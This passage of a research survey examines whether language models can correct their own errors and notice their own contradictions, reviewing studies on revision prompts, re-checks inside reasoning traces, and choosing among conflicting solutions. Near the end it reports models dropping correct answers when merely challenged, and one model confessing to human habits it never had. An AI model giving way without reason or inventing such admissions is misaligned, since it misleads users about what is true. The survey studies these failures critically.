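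In Zhang's larger panel, the effect of revision also differed between tasks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang did not use the same prompts and output limits throughout, so the type of task may not be the only reason for these differences.

### A second look or only a second try

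A revised answer has had more computation than a first answer. An experimenter therefore has to compare the revised answer with another attempt that used a similar amount of computation before attributing any gain to the review itself. Stav and colleagues compared it only with the first answer.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how much it matters whether a model sees its failed answer before retrying. Small coding models got up to eight more attempts at programs that had failed their tests. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the failures were identified by tests, but the same comparison applies there. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B (2024) solved 56.6% of the tasks on the first attempt. With retries, it reached 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output before each one, and 74.9% when it received only the original task, with no mention of the failure.

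The reason appears to be anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Telling them only that the program was wrong worked about as well as showing them the test output. With the 7B model, the difference between seeing the failed program and starting afresh was not significant. Verma's scoring favours variety because a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, but a user without tests would not know which attempt to keep.

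*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) lacks such a comparison, which weakens its evidence. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic. After a wrong answer, the model saw its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that did not reveal the correct answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

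Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake when shown its answer won't find it without the answer. That is plausible, but their test also requires the model to turn any mistake it finds into a useful hint. The 4.4-point gain is hard to interpret because the models retried only questions they had got wrong. They could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and retrying without a hint might have gained just as much.

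The first answer can also be a poor baseline because the prompt for it was badly written. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that self-correction improves accuracy on their benchmark, CorrectBench, especially on complex reasoning. They tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The largest gain came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A baseline below that suggests that something in the first prompt or the scoring lowered the models' results.

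On school mathematics in CorrectBench, Self-Refine raised scores by 5.3 points, while simply asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start raised them by 5.5. Among the other intrinsic methods, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its answer through a set of verification questions, raised scores by 5.8 points, while Reflexion, which uses written self-reflection, lowered them by 18.8 points when used without external tools.

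Zhang's most striking gain may have a similar explanation. Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 17.4%, which is very low for school mathematics. The models in CorrectBench, including this one, averaged 86.5% on questions from the same dataset. Part of Llama's 25.5-point gain may therefore be recovery from a prompt or an output limit that kept it from working out its first answer.

### What the instruction asks for

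Zhang also held the first answers fixed and varied only the instruction to revise. Across 11 models answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, all five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

An instruction can also prevent revision. OLMo-3-7B, one of the models in Zhang's panel, got the same 533 school mathematics problems right before and after its review. The prompt asked it to keep or change its answer, and the program counted unclear replies as "keep". The outcome was "keep" in 1,301 of the 1,319 cases, 432 of them by default. The stable score came from this rule and is not evidence of careful checking. In Codenames, a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 by contrast replaced its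 clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

Wan and colleagues found large differences between methods on five puzzle and mathematics tasks. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, initially averaged 69%, compared with 61% after Self-Refine and 72% after their own method, in which the model restates the problem's variables and constraints and then writes a new solution. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 88% with this method but fell to 26% with Self-Refine. The restatement may help by getting the model to solve the problem again without first finding its mistake.

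One of their results suggests that scores of this sort can be misleading. The reasoning model o3-mini fell from 87% to 0% on the Game of 24 when it used a checklist-based method. It seems more likely that the model failed to return its answers in the required form than that it reconsidered and rejected every correct solution.

Some instructions also give the model new information. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, report that repeated instructions improved the answers of Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 on six tasks, including reducing social bias and toxic language, until performance levelled off. A typical instruction asked for an answer that was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. A model can follow that request without noticing anything wrong with its earlier answer. When the researchers gave Zephyr-7B immoral instructions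 instead, its internal activations moved towards toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The model was following the latest instruction, which is a different ability from finding a mistake that nobody has pointed out.

### Whether stronger models correct more of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that, among three older models tested on 500 of the harder school mathematics problems, the better models were worse at correcting themselves. In separate tests, Li asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct and whether it could fix them. The last column below, calculated from Li's counts, gives the share of right answers that a model could change to wrong ones before the review lowered its overall accuracy.

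| Model | Wrong at first | Called its wrong solution incorrect | Corrected it | Could afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.2% |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In the models' own classifications, 44% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or setting it up wrongly, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. Such errors should be harder to fix than arithmetic slips.

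The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. The 95% interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of the other two models. A few mistakes in the answer key would also lower its rate noticeably. Li did not measure how many right answers the models changed to wrong ones, so it isn't known whether any of the three would have gained from a review.

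Data from newer models are also inconclusive. On the BBEH questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was by far the most accurate of the models that Stav and colleagues tested, but it corrected about 9% of its errors, while the others corrected 14% to 24%. On the logical formulas, it corrected all its errors. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

Li found that Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect but corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many that it would have judged to be right. It could do this by solving the problem again and getting a different result, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model noticed a mistake. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 82% is hard to interpret because Li doesn't report how often the model called correct solutions incorrect.

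### What a new chat changes

The studies above mostly had the model revise its answer. Another approach is to ask only for a verdict on the answer, in a new chat where the model isn't already arguing for it.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to review solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for students. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, although its solution contained no such examination. The final answer, *n* = 1, was right. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new chat and asked whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, it answered yes.

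DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all their solutions with confirmed faults, but they also flagged many other solutions. Weaker models missed most of their faulty solutions, with Qwen 72B flagging 3 of 10 and DeepSeek V3 flagging 1 of 3. Although Claude flagged every faulty solution, it identified only 17 of the 21 faulty steps.

Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the strongest models know that they are making logical errors. It is safer to conclude only that these models can recognise the errors when someone asks about them. Besides starting a new chat, the researchers directed the model to one step at a time and asked eight specific questions about it, which they had not asked in the original chat. In addition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking screened the solutions, so the sample consists of errors that a version of Claude could already detect. The code-rating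 experiment by Khullar and colleagues, in which GPT-5 judged its own programs more accurately in a fresh chat, is better evidence that the context itself matters.

A new chat may still contain the reasoning that led to the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports that this reasoning can sway the verdict. Three Qwen3 models from 2025 answered factual questions and then judged whether their answers were correct. Each model did this straight after answering, and also as a separate judge, with and without the reasoning.

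| Model | Answers that were right | Accepted straight after answering | Accepted as separate judge, with reasoning | Accepted as separate judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

The two smaller models accepted their answers about equally often in the two settings that showed the reasoning, and less often when they saw only the answer. For them, seeing a fluent argument mattered more than having just written it. The largest model did not follow this pattern. When the reasoning was hidden, the 8B model accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and its verdicts were correct about 63% of the time in all three settings.

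A stronger judge can make better use of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a set of Qwen3-8B's answers, 23.2% of which were right. It accepted 43.0% from the answer alone and 18.8% after reading the reasoning, and its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. However, judges also reacted to features of the reasoning unrelated to the answer. On another set of questions, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so these results may underestimate what current reasoning models can do.

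An experimenter who shows a model its own contradictory answers should therefore test it both with and without the supporting arguments. The arguments might help a strong model find the mistake but lead a weak one to accept both answers.

### Re-checking inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often review their answers without being asked. They reach an answer partway through their chain of thought, write something like "wait, let me check" and continue. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this behavior in eight models, including gpt-oss-20b and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to find each point in a trace where the reasoning model reached an answer to the mathematics problem, then compared each answer with the next.

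More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the checks than they seem, because the 90% figure combines checks that rightly confirmed a correct answer with checks that confirmed a wrong one. The models' final answers were also more accurate than their first ones, so the models corrected more answers than they spoiled. By contrast, many of the models in Zhang's panel did worse when a user asked them to revise. One possible reason for the difference is that a model checking its work unprompted has no user to satisfy by changing its answer.

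Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied re-checks of intermediate results, such as a derivative or a sum. In Qwen3-8B, about 85% to 95% of these re-checks only confirmed the result, according to labels assigned by GPT-5. Even so, a trace with ten re-checks, each with an independent 5% chance of catching an error, would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. But when the researchers steered models away from re-checks that past experience suggested were unnecessary, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with little effect on accuracy, so they probably didn't need many of the checks.

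Other studies found less benefit from what a model writes after its first complete answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, leaving out cases in which both were right. Of the remaining cases, 13.0% to 21.2% had a right first solution and a wrong later one, while only 0.9% to 7.1% showed the reverse.

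This seems to contradict the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found, even though the two studies shared some models and problems. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues assessed the later solutions. A model could write a faulty alternative, then drop it and return to its original answer. This would look harmful in Jiang and colleagues' analysis but not in Kang and colleagues'.

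Averages may also hide much of what happens on individual problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) followed separate runs through repeated rounds of reflection on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The pass rate rose sharply in some runs and stayed flat or fell in others.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted error signals into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, pointing to mistakes from early in the trace. While the model was still working on its first solution, it corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases and refused to correct the mistake in another 31.1%, leaving about 5% that were real corrections. A model that acknowledges a conflict between two finished answers might likewise edit the text without changing the argument that produced the conflict.

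The amount of text in the context can also affect checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model continue almost finished reasoning traces, with and without extra text in the prompt. With a long addition, 46% of the continuations ended the reasoning, compared with 21% without it, and words such as "wait" and "but" became rarer. Conversations with several turns showed the same trend. Showing a reasoning model two long answers together could therefore make it check less when there is a contradiction to find, although this experiment did not include any contradictions.

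## Experiments that give a model several conflicting solutions and ask for one answer

A model that solves the same problem several times in separate contexts often reaches different answers. Researchers usually take a majority vote, which selects the most common final answer and ignores the reasoning. Many have tried to get better results by putting the conflicting solutions into one context and asking a model, often the one that wrote them, for a single answer.

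These experiments come close to the missing direct test of whether models notice their own contradictions. The model wrote each of the conflicting solutions without seeing the others, and the solutions often still include their supporting arguments. But the researchers want a correct answer, so they score whether the final answer is correct, not whether the model reports a conflict.

### Selecting one candidate

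Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, had reasoning models choose among their own solutions to competition mathematics problems:

1. The model solves the problem many times, each time in a separate context.
2. A second model shortens each solution to a summary.
3. The first model reads up to 16 numbered summaries. The prompt asks it to group them by final answer, explain the contradictions between the answers, discard solutions with clear errors and compare the rest.
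4. It gives the number of the best solution. With 64 candidates, the winners of the first round go into a second one.

With 64 solutions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, the vote was right on 68.4% of 256 problems. GenSelect was right on 72.1%, or 73.4% when the researchers ran the selection eight times and took a vote. At least one of the 64 solutions was right on 85.2% of the problems, so repeated selection closed about 30% of the gap between the original vote and a perfect selector. When QwQ judged each solution alone, accuracy was 69.1%, so comparing solutions helped more than judging them separately.

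Selection also uses computation that could have generated more solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore compared generating 32 solutions and taking a vote with generating 16 solutions and running 16 rounds of selection. Selection scored higher, with 71.9% against 68.0% for QwQ and 87.1% against 84.4% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. With a quarter of that computation, DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with both methods.

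### Thinking again only when two answers disagree

In *GenSelect* the model reads arguments. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, showed it only two final answers. Their procedure, JointThinking, has three steps:

1. The model answers once with long reasoning and once without it.
2. If the answers agree, the procedure returns that answer.
3. If they differ, the model reasons again. The researchers write the opening of this new reasoning themselves. It names both answers and adds that one of them is correct or both are wrong.

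The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for four of the six models, all from the first half of 2025.

| Model | One attempt | Vote of three | Second look at one answer | JointThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 77.4% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 84.2% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
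| Qwen3-14B | 85.0% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions but count as much as the larger ones, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Unlike the second look at one answer, JointThinking shows the model a rival answer, and it skips rethinking when the two answers agree. This matters because rethinking can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in the experiments on reviewing a single answer.

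In the published counts for 1,319 school mathematics problems, the 32B model gave two different answers to 85. Its accuracy implies that it got 78 of those right after rethinking, whereas keeping the answer from its long reasoning would have left it with 32 right. The 7B model gave two different answers to 199 problems and got 132 right after rethinking, compared with 89 if it had kept its long-reasoning answers. Both models clearly did better after rethinking, though a fresh attempt at the same problems might have produced some of the improvement.

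### Treating the disagreements as the hard parts

*Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The model solves a problem from several perspectives, explains where and why the results differ, turns the differences into a checklist, and revises the solutions until they agree.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, use the disagreements to decide where to work hardest:

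1. A model writes 25 independent solutions.
2. A reviewer, which is a new call to a model, reads them and marks the steps that all of them share. These need only a brief check.
3. The reviewer finds the steps at which the solutions part and works out which version is sound.
4. It writes a new solution that keeps the verified steps and replaces the disputed ones, with fresh reasoning if every version is wrong.

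A recursive variant runs eight reviewers at a time and passes their solutions to the next round. It stops when all eight agree or the budget runs out.

With gpt-oss-120b on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a single attempt was right 74.3% of the time, and the correct answer had a majority among the original solutions on 76.7% of the problems. One reviewer was right 88.1% of the time, and the recursive variant reached 93.3%. On MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems, one reviewer (84.6%) did no better than a majority vote (85.0%).

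Some of the larger gains are less convincing. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 20.8% to 51.4% on MATH500, but the distilled DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 78% on that benchmark in the JointThinking study. The first prompt or its required output format probably lowered Llama's initial score.

Wen and colleagues also gave each model a mixed pool of solutions from four models. On AIME 2024, about 23% of the solutions in such a pool would be correct, yet Llama 3.3 scored 62.4% after reading it, compared with 13.2% unaided. Llama may have recognised correct solutions it could not have found itself, or it may have chosen the most common answer. Wrong answers to these problems are often scattered over many values, so the right answer could be the most common one even with 23% of the votes. The researchers don't report the result of a vote over the mixed pool. The stronger gpt-oss-120b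 did worse with the mixed pool (84.0%) than with its own solutions.

### Eight candidates, five of them wrong

A small example shows what a model must find when comparing solutions if it is to do better than a vote. Suppose a model has counted the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5, and has done so eight times.

| | Five candidates | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 2 | 50 | 50 |
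| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Numbers on both lists | overlooked | 10 |
| Answer | 70 | 60 |

The vote returns 70, which is wrong. A candidate picked at random would be right three times in eight. Noticing that 70 and 60 conflict narrows the choice to two answers at best and gives no reason to prefer either.

To do better, the model must find that the solutions agree on the first two counts and differ on the third. It must then check whether 50 + 20 counts any number twice. The sum counts 10 twice, for example, because 10 is a multiple of both 2 and 5. Solutions that give 50 + 20 as the total are therefore wrong, however many of them there are.

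Solutions by the same model often share an oversight, and five solutions with the same oversight are hardly more evidence than one. The vote would be a good guide if the candidates' errors were independent. If each candidate had an independent 70% chance of being right and only one wrong answer were possible, the larger group would be right in 84% of five-to-three splits (0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²)).

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a real case with twelve solutions to a question about a taxpayer's relatives. Eight misidentified the taxpayer and answered False, while four identified the relationship correctly and answered True. When the researchers merged the solutions into a graph of steps, the True and False solutions diverged at a single step.

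However, a comparer that always sided with the minority would do badly. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that when three models in a debate split two to one, the minority was right in 25.5% of 686 cases. Suppose the majority was right in all the others. A comparer that chose the minority answer in half the cases where it was right would then be no more accurate than a majority vote if it also chose the minority answer in more than 17% of the cases where the majority was right.

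Training can help models judge when to accept the majority answer and when to reject it. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, gave Qwen3-1.7B eight solutions to each problem and asked it to write a final one. Without special training, the model scored 63.6% on AIME 2024, below the 67.9% from majority voting. Training raised its score to 70.7% when the examples included some in which the majority was right, but only to 64.2% when the majority was wrong in every example.

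Showing a model only the point of divergence can also help. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged solutions by small models into a tree and had an auditor compare the steps just after each split. The auditor was on average about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, while a judge without the tree did roughly as well as the vote. The researchers also trained the auditor not to follow the majority, so the tree alone may not explain the gain.

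The size of the split between right and wrong solutions does not show whether a model will compare them successfully. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked its own solutions without seeing the final answers. On questions that it almost never got right, it ranked correct solutions below wrong ones more often than above them. Even when every pool had two right solutions and six wrong ones, it ranked them better on questions that it usually answered correctly. The lack of knowledge that leads a model to produce mostly wrong solutions can therefore also make it hard for the model to recognise the correct ones. Across all the pools, combining votes with rankings still raised accuracy from 63.8% to about 70.9%.

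### What the conflicting reasoning adds

In *ReSolve*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran several controls to separate the benefit of reading conflicting solutions from the benefit of another attempt. They used 130 competition problems and a four-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025.

ReSolve starts with four solutions to a problem. If their answers agree, it returns that answer. If they differ, or if none reached an answer, the model reads one solution for each answer, along with the vote counts, and writes a new solution, which joins the pool. The process can repeat up to three times. The researchers ran it on two independently sampled pools of solutions to the same problems.

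| Method | Correct, first pool | Correct, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over four solutions | 91 | 92 |
| Vote over eight solutions | 94 | 96 |
| ReSolve with the reasoning removed | 93 | not run |
| ReSolve | 100 | 99 |
| Perfect choice among the four solutions | 99 | 100 |

ReSolve never turned a correct vote over the same four solutions into a wrong answer, and its advantage over that vote is statistically clear. Its advantage over a vote on eight solutions is not statistically clear, although it used 46% to 47% fewer tokens. The experiment therefore shows that reading the conflicting solutions uses computation efficiently, but not that it is more accurate than sampling more solutions.

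Without the reasoning, the model still saw the competing answers and their vote counts, so it could tell that they conflicted. It got only two more problems right than the vote did, compared with nine more when it also saw the reasoning. That suggests the arguments matter more than the conflict alone, but the evidence is thin. In three of the seven problems that made the difference, no solution had reached an answer, so there were no competing answers to compare. The model also ran out of output space in 20 of the 65 calls that left out the reasoning.

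The first pool contained 38 problems with conflicting answers. The vote got 17 of them right, using eight solutions got 20, and ReSolve got 23. A perfect selector would have got 25.

In an earlier run on 160 problems, the researchers compared having the model read existing solutions with having it start afresh. They used the 58 problems without an agreed answer and gave both methods the same output limit. Fresh attempts left the total at 119 correct of the 160, the same as the vote, while one call that read the existing solutions raised it to 126. The prompts were worded differently, so the control is imperfect, but this comparison is the most direct sign that the model benefited from the solutions and not just from trying again.

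Agreement was also useful for deciding which problems to recheck. Of the 86 agreed answers, 12 were wrong, and an extra check of all 86 corrected none of them. Conflicting answers showed where a second look could help, but they did not reveal all of the model's errors.

A model can correct an error on one call and undo the correction on the next, as happened with one geometry problem. Three solutions gave 153 because they left out a triangle, and one gave the correct answer, 104. ReSolve ended with 104 after two calls. A version with a more general instruction gave 104 on its first call but returned to 153 on its second.

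### Answers that none of the candidates contained

A selector can't succeed if every candidate is wrong, but a model that writes a new solution might. This happened in JointThinking, where the 32B model disagreed with itself on 85 problems and both answers were wrong on 22 of them. It got 78 of the 85 right, so it must have solved at least 15 of those 22. With only two candidates, though, another attempt can easily produce an answer that neither candidate gave.

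ReSolve solved three problems in the first pool and two in the second for which none of the four original solutions was correct. The three correct answers in the first pool all came from unfinished solutions. In an example from the earlier run, one attempt had found a useful identity for a polynomial but stopped there, and the model completed it. Completing an unfinished solution uses earlier reasoning but doesn't resolve a conflict.

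Wen and colleagues give the example of a problem about placing black and white chips on a five-by-five grid. Four reviewers answered 1024, 13806, 1024 and 122 in the first round. Two switched to the correct answer, 902, in the second round, and all four gave it in the third. The researchers describe this as a correct solution emerging from wrong proposals only. However, a first-round reviewer who answered 1024 had listed 902 among the "other proposed counts" and rejected it, so 902 seems to have been among the original proposals. In the later rounds, the reviewers probably recovered a rejected minority answer.

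In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) tested the idea outside mathematics, on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 programming problems. One model directs the work but doesn't solve anything. It can request a new attempt, request a comparison of several candidates, or propose one as final, which triggers an attempt to refute it. Meng and Zhang note that a comparison can produce an answer that none of the compared candidates gave, but they don't count how often this happened.

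Their results for two rival methods allow a rough estimate. Both start from the same samples. In one, a final call picks a candidate. In the other, which comes from *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025), the final call writes a new answer. For each method, Meng and Zhang report its accuracy and its conversion rate, which is how often it returned a right answer when its pool contained one. Dividing accuracy by conversion gives the share of questions with a right answer in the pool:

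| Model | Samples only | Samples plus the newly written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94% | 94% |

The second column would be higher if the new answers had often been right when all the samples were wrong. On these exam questions, the models apparently improved by recognising a right answer among the samples and gained almost nothing from inventing new answers. Removing ODSA's own comparisons lowered accuracy on the same questions by only 0.6 to 2.0 points, which is within the variation between runs.

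### How much the instructions give away

In ReSolve and JointThinking, a program detects the conflict by checking whether the final answers, usually numbers, match. These experiments therefore don't show whether the model could find a conflict between two essays.

The prompts also state that the solutions disagree or ask the model to look for disagreement. *Self-Contrast* tests how much this matters. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 0.8 points when it reviewed one solution and rose by 0.1 when it evaluated two. It rose by 0.9 when Zhang and colleagues told it to contrast the two and list what to re-examine. On a second set of problems, the changes were +0.7, +0.8 and +2.5. Having two solutions in the context did little unless the model was asked about their differences. The effects are small and the model is old, but newer studies rarely include this comparison.

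JointThinking begins the model's own reasoning with a statement that there are two candidate answers, so it can't show whether the model would have noticed them without being told. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 71.3% when they placed the two answers at the start of its reasoning, compared with 62.1% when they put them in the user's message.

In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the model reached the right answer without finding its mistake. The problem asks for the highest original price of shoes that a customer with $43 can afford after a 20% discount and a 7.5% sales tax. The 32B model answered $49.94 with long reasoning and $50 without it. In the second round, it solved the problem again, got $50, and suggested that "someone" had rounded down to keep the total below $43. The model had actually made a division error, calculating 43 ÷ 1.075 as about 39.95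 instead of 40.

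## What models say when told that they contradicted themselves

In most of the experiments on conflicting solutions, a program or a prompt pointed out the disagreement. A user can do the same by telling a chatbot that it gave a different answer elsewhere and asking which answer it stands by. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this between June and September 2024 with ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on the same underlying model as ChatGPT.

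The researchers asked what counts as knowing how to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. In another, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Two parallel stories were about swimming and cycling. The researchers asked in English and in Japanese whether the person knows how to do the activity, and told the chatbot to answer only yes or no. They asked each question in five new chats, and in five more if the answers differed.

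Some chatbots gave different answers to the same question in the same language. Claude answered Yes to the English cycling question in 2 of 10 chats, ChatGPT answered Yes to the Japanese version in 4 of 10, and Gemini answered Yes to the Japanese skiing question in 5 of 10. Copilot was consistent within each language, but it answered No to the skiing question five times in English and Yes five times in Japanese.

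The researchers then returned to one of the chats, said that the chatbot had given the opposite answer in other chats, and asked: "What is your real answer? Please think again." They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Steadfast:** the model denies the conflict, because it takes the questions to be different.
- **Meta-inconsistency:** the model accepts that there is a conflict and corrects it, but in different directions in different chats.
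- **Self-consistency:** the model accepts the conflict and always settles on the same answer.

When a chatbot gave conflicting answers to the same question in the same language, it never denied the conflict, but ChatGPT and Claude corrected it in inconsistent directions. Copilot had no such conflict, so Gemini was apparently the only one to correct its answers consistently. When answers conflicted between languages, Copilot admitted the conflict but corrected it inconsistently, while Gemini denied it three times, always in Japanese. The study is qualitative, and these results come from a small number of exchanges with chatbots that are now outdated.

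Admitting the contradiction in this test can't count as detecting it, because the chatbots had no access to the other chats and had to rely on the user's account of what they had said there.

### How two corrections can leave the contradiction in place

Suppose a user asks in two chats whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, which it is, and challenges the model in both:

| | Chat 1 | Chat 2 |
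|---|---|---|
| First answer | No | Yes |
| The user says that elsewhere the model answered | Yes | No |
| Answer after an apology | Yes | No |

The model has swapped its two answers between the chats, and in the second chat it has given up the right one. Each reply still looks like a successful correction to someone who reads only that chat.

Let *y* be the probability that the model changes a Yes when challenged, and *n* the probability that it changes a No. If the two chats are independent, the contradiction survives when both answers change or neither does, which has probability

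$$yn + (1-y)(1-n).$$

If the model changes its answer at the same rate *s* whatever it first answered, the share of contradictions that remain is *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which is never less than one half. A model that always changes its answer keeps every contradiction, because it changes both answers. To remove them all, it must always change one of the two answers and never the other.

Even that would not prove that the model can identify the correct answer. A model that answered No whenever a user challenged it would be self-consistent, but it would always end up wrong about the Salar.

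### When denying the conflict is reasonable

Some apparent contradictions disappear when the questions are read differently. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 68% of Japanese speakers judged that the person who had only studied skiing knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. For the singer, 17% of Japanese speakers said that the person knows how to sing well, compared with 79% of English speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that the usual translations express different concepts. If so, "No" in English and "Yes" in Japanese can both be correct answers about the skier without contradicting each other, because the two questions mean different things, which philosophers call a faultless disagreement.

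Copilot could have used this defence, since its answers about the skier and the singer matched the majority of speakers in both languages, but it conceded that they were inconsistent. Gemini did defend its answers, though the defence fitted them less well. Its English answer was that the singer does not know how, and its Japanese answer was that the singer does, which is the reverse of what most speakers say.

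The argument depends on the survey differences coming from language rather than culture. The researchers think they do because they know of no cultural difference that would push the two stories in opposite directions. A developer might also want a chatbot to give the same answer in every language, which the researchers treat as an open policy question.

The defence doesn't cover ChatGPT's differing answers to the cycling question, where the story, wording and language were all the same. An experimenter should therefore accept a denial only if the model can name a second reading that the questions allow and that makes both answers true.

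### A scale from excuse to admission

In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) tried to score how models respond to an alleged inconsistency. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote 200 variations on 20 scenarios, and three 2024 models (Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3) responded to them. Llama 3.1 405B graded the responses on several scales, one of which ran from 0 (extreme rationalization with no admission) to 3 (a direct admission of inconsistency).

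DeepSeek V3 averaged 2.41, Mixtral 2.25 and Llama 2.21. Under the grader's instructions, these scores mean the models mostly acknowledged the inconsistency. But the study's main text treats a high score as a sign of more elaborate justification and concludes that the models rationalize extensively. The instructions also labelled the scale "Rationalization & Justification Complexity", so the grader may not have scored every response in the same direction.

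In the published example, the prompt says that "you" consider yourself environmentally conscious yet often use single-use plastics, and asks how you reconcile the two. The model replied that this contradiction "has weighed heavily on my mind", and added that it recycles, takes public transport and has started carrying a reusable water bottle. None of this can be true of a language model. It may have taken the accusation literally and confessed to something it had not done. Or it may have been playing the person described in the prompt, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it handles its own contradictions.

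### Giving way because of the challenge

A model may concede simply because someone challenged it. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured this with 700 multiple-choice questions and six models from 2024 and early 2025. After the first answer, the user sent eight messages in random order, such as "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagree, an insult, and a suggestion that a wrong option was correct. None of the messages gave a reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% of the questions correctly at first but averaged 63% over the eight rounds, while GPT-4o fell from 78% to 71%.

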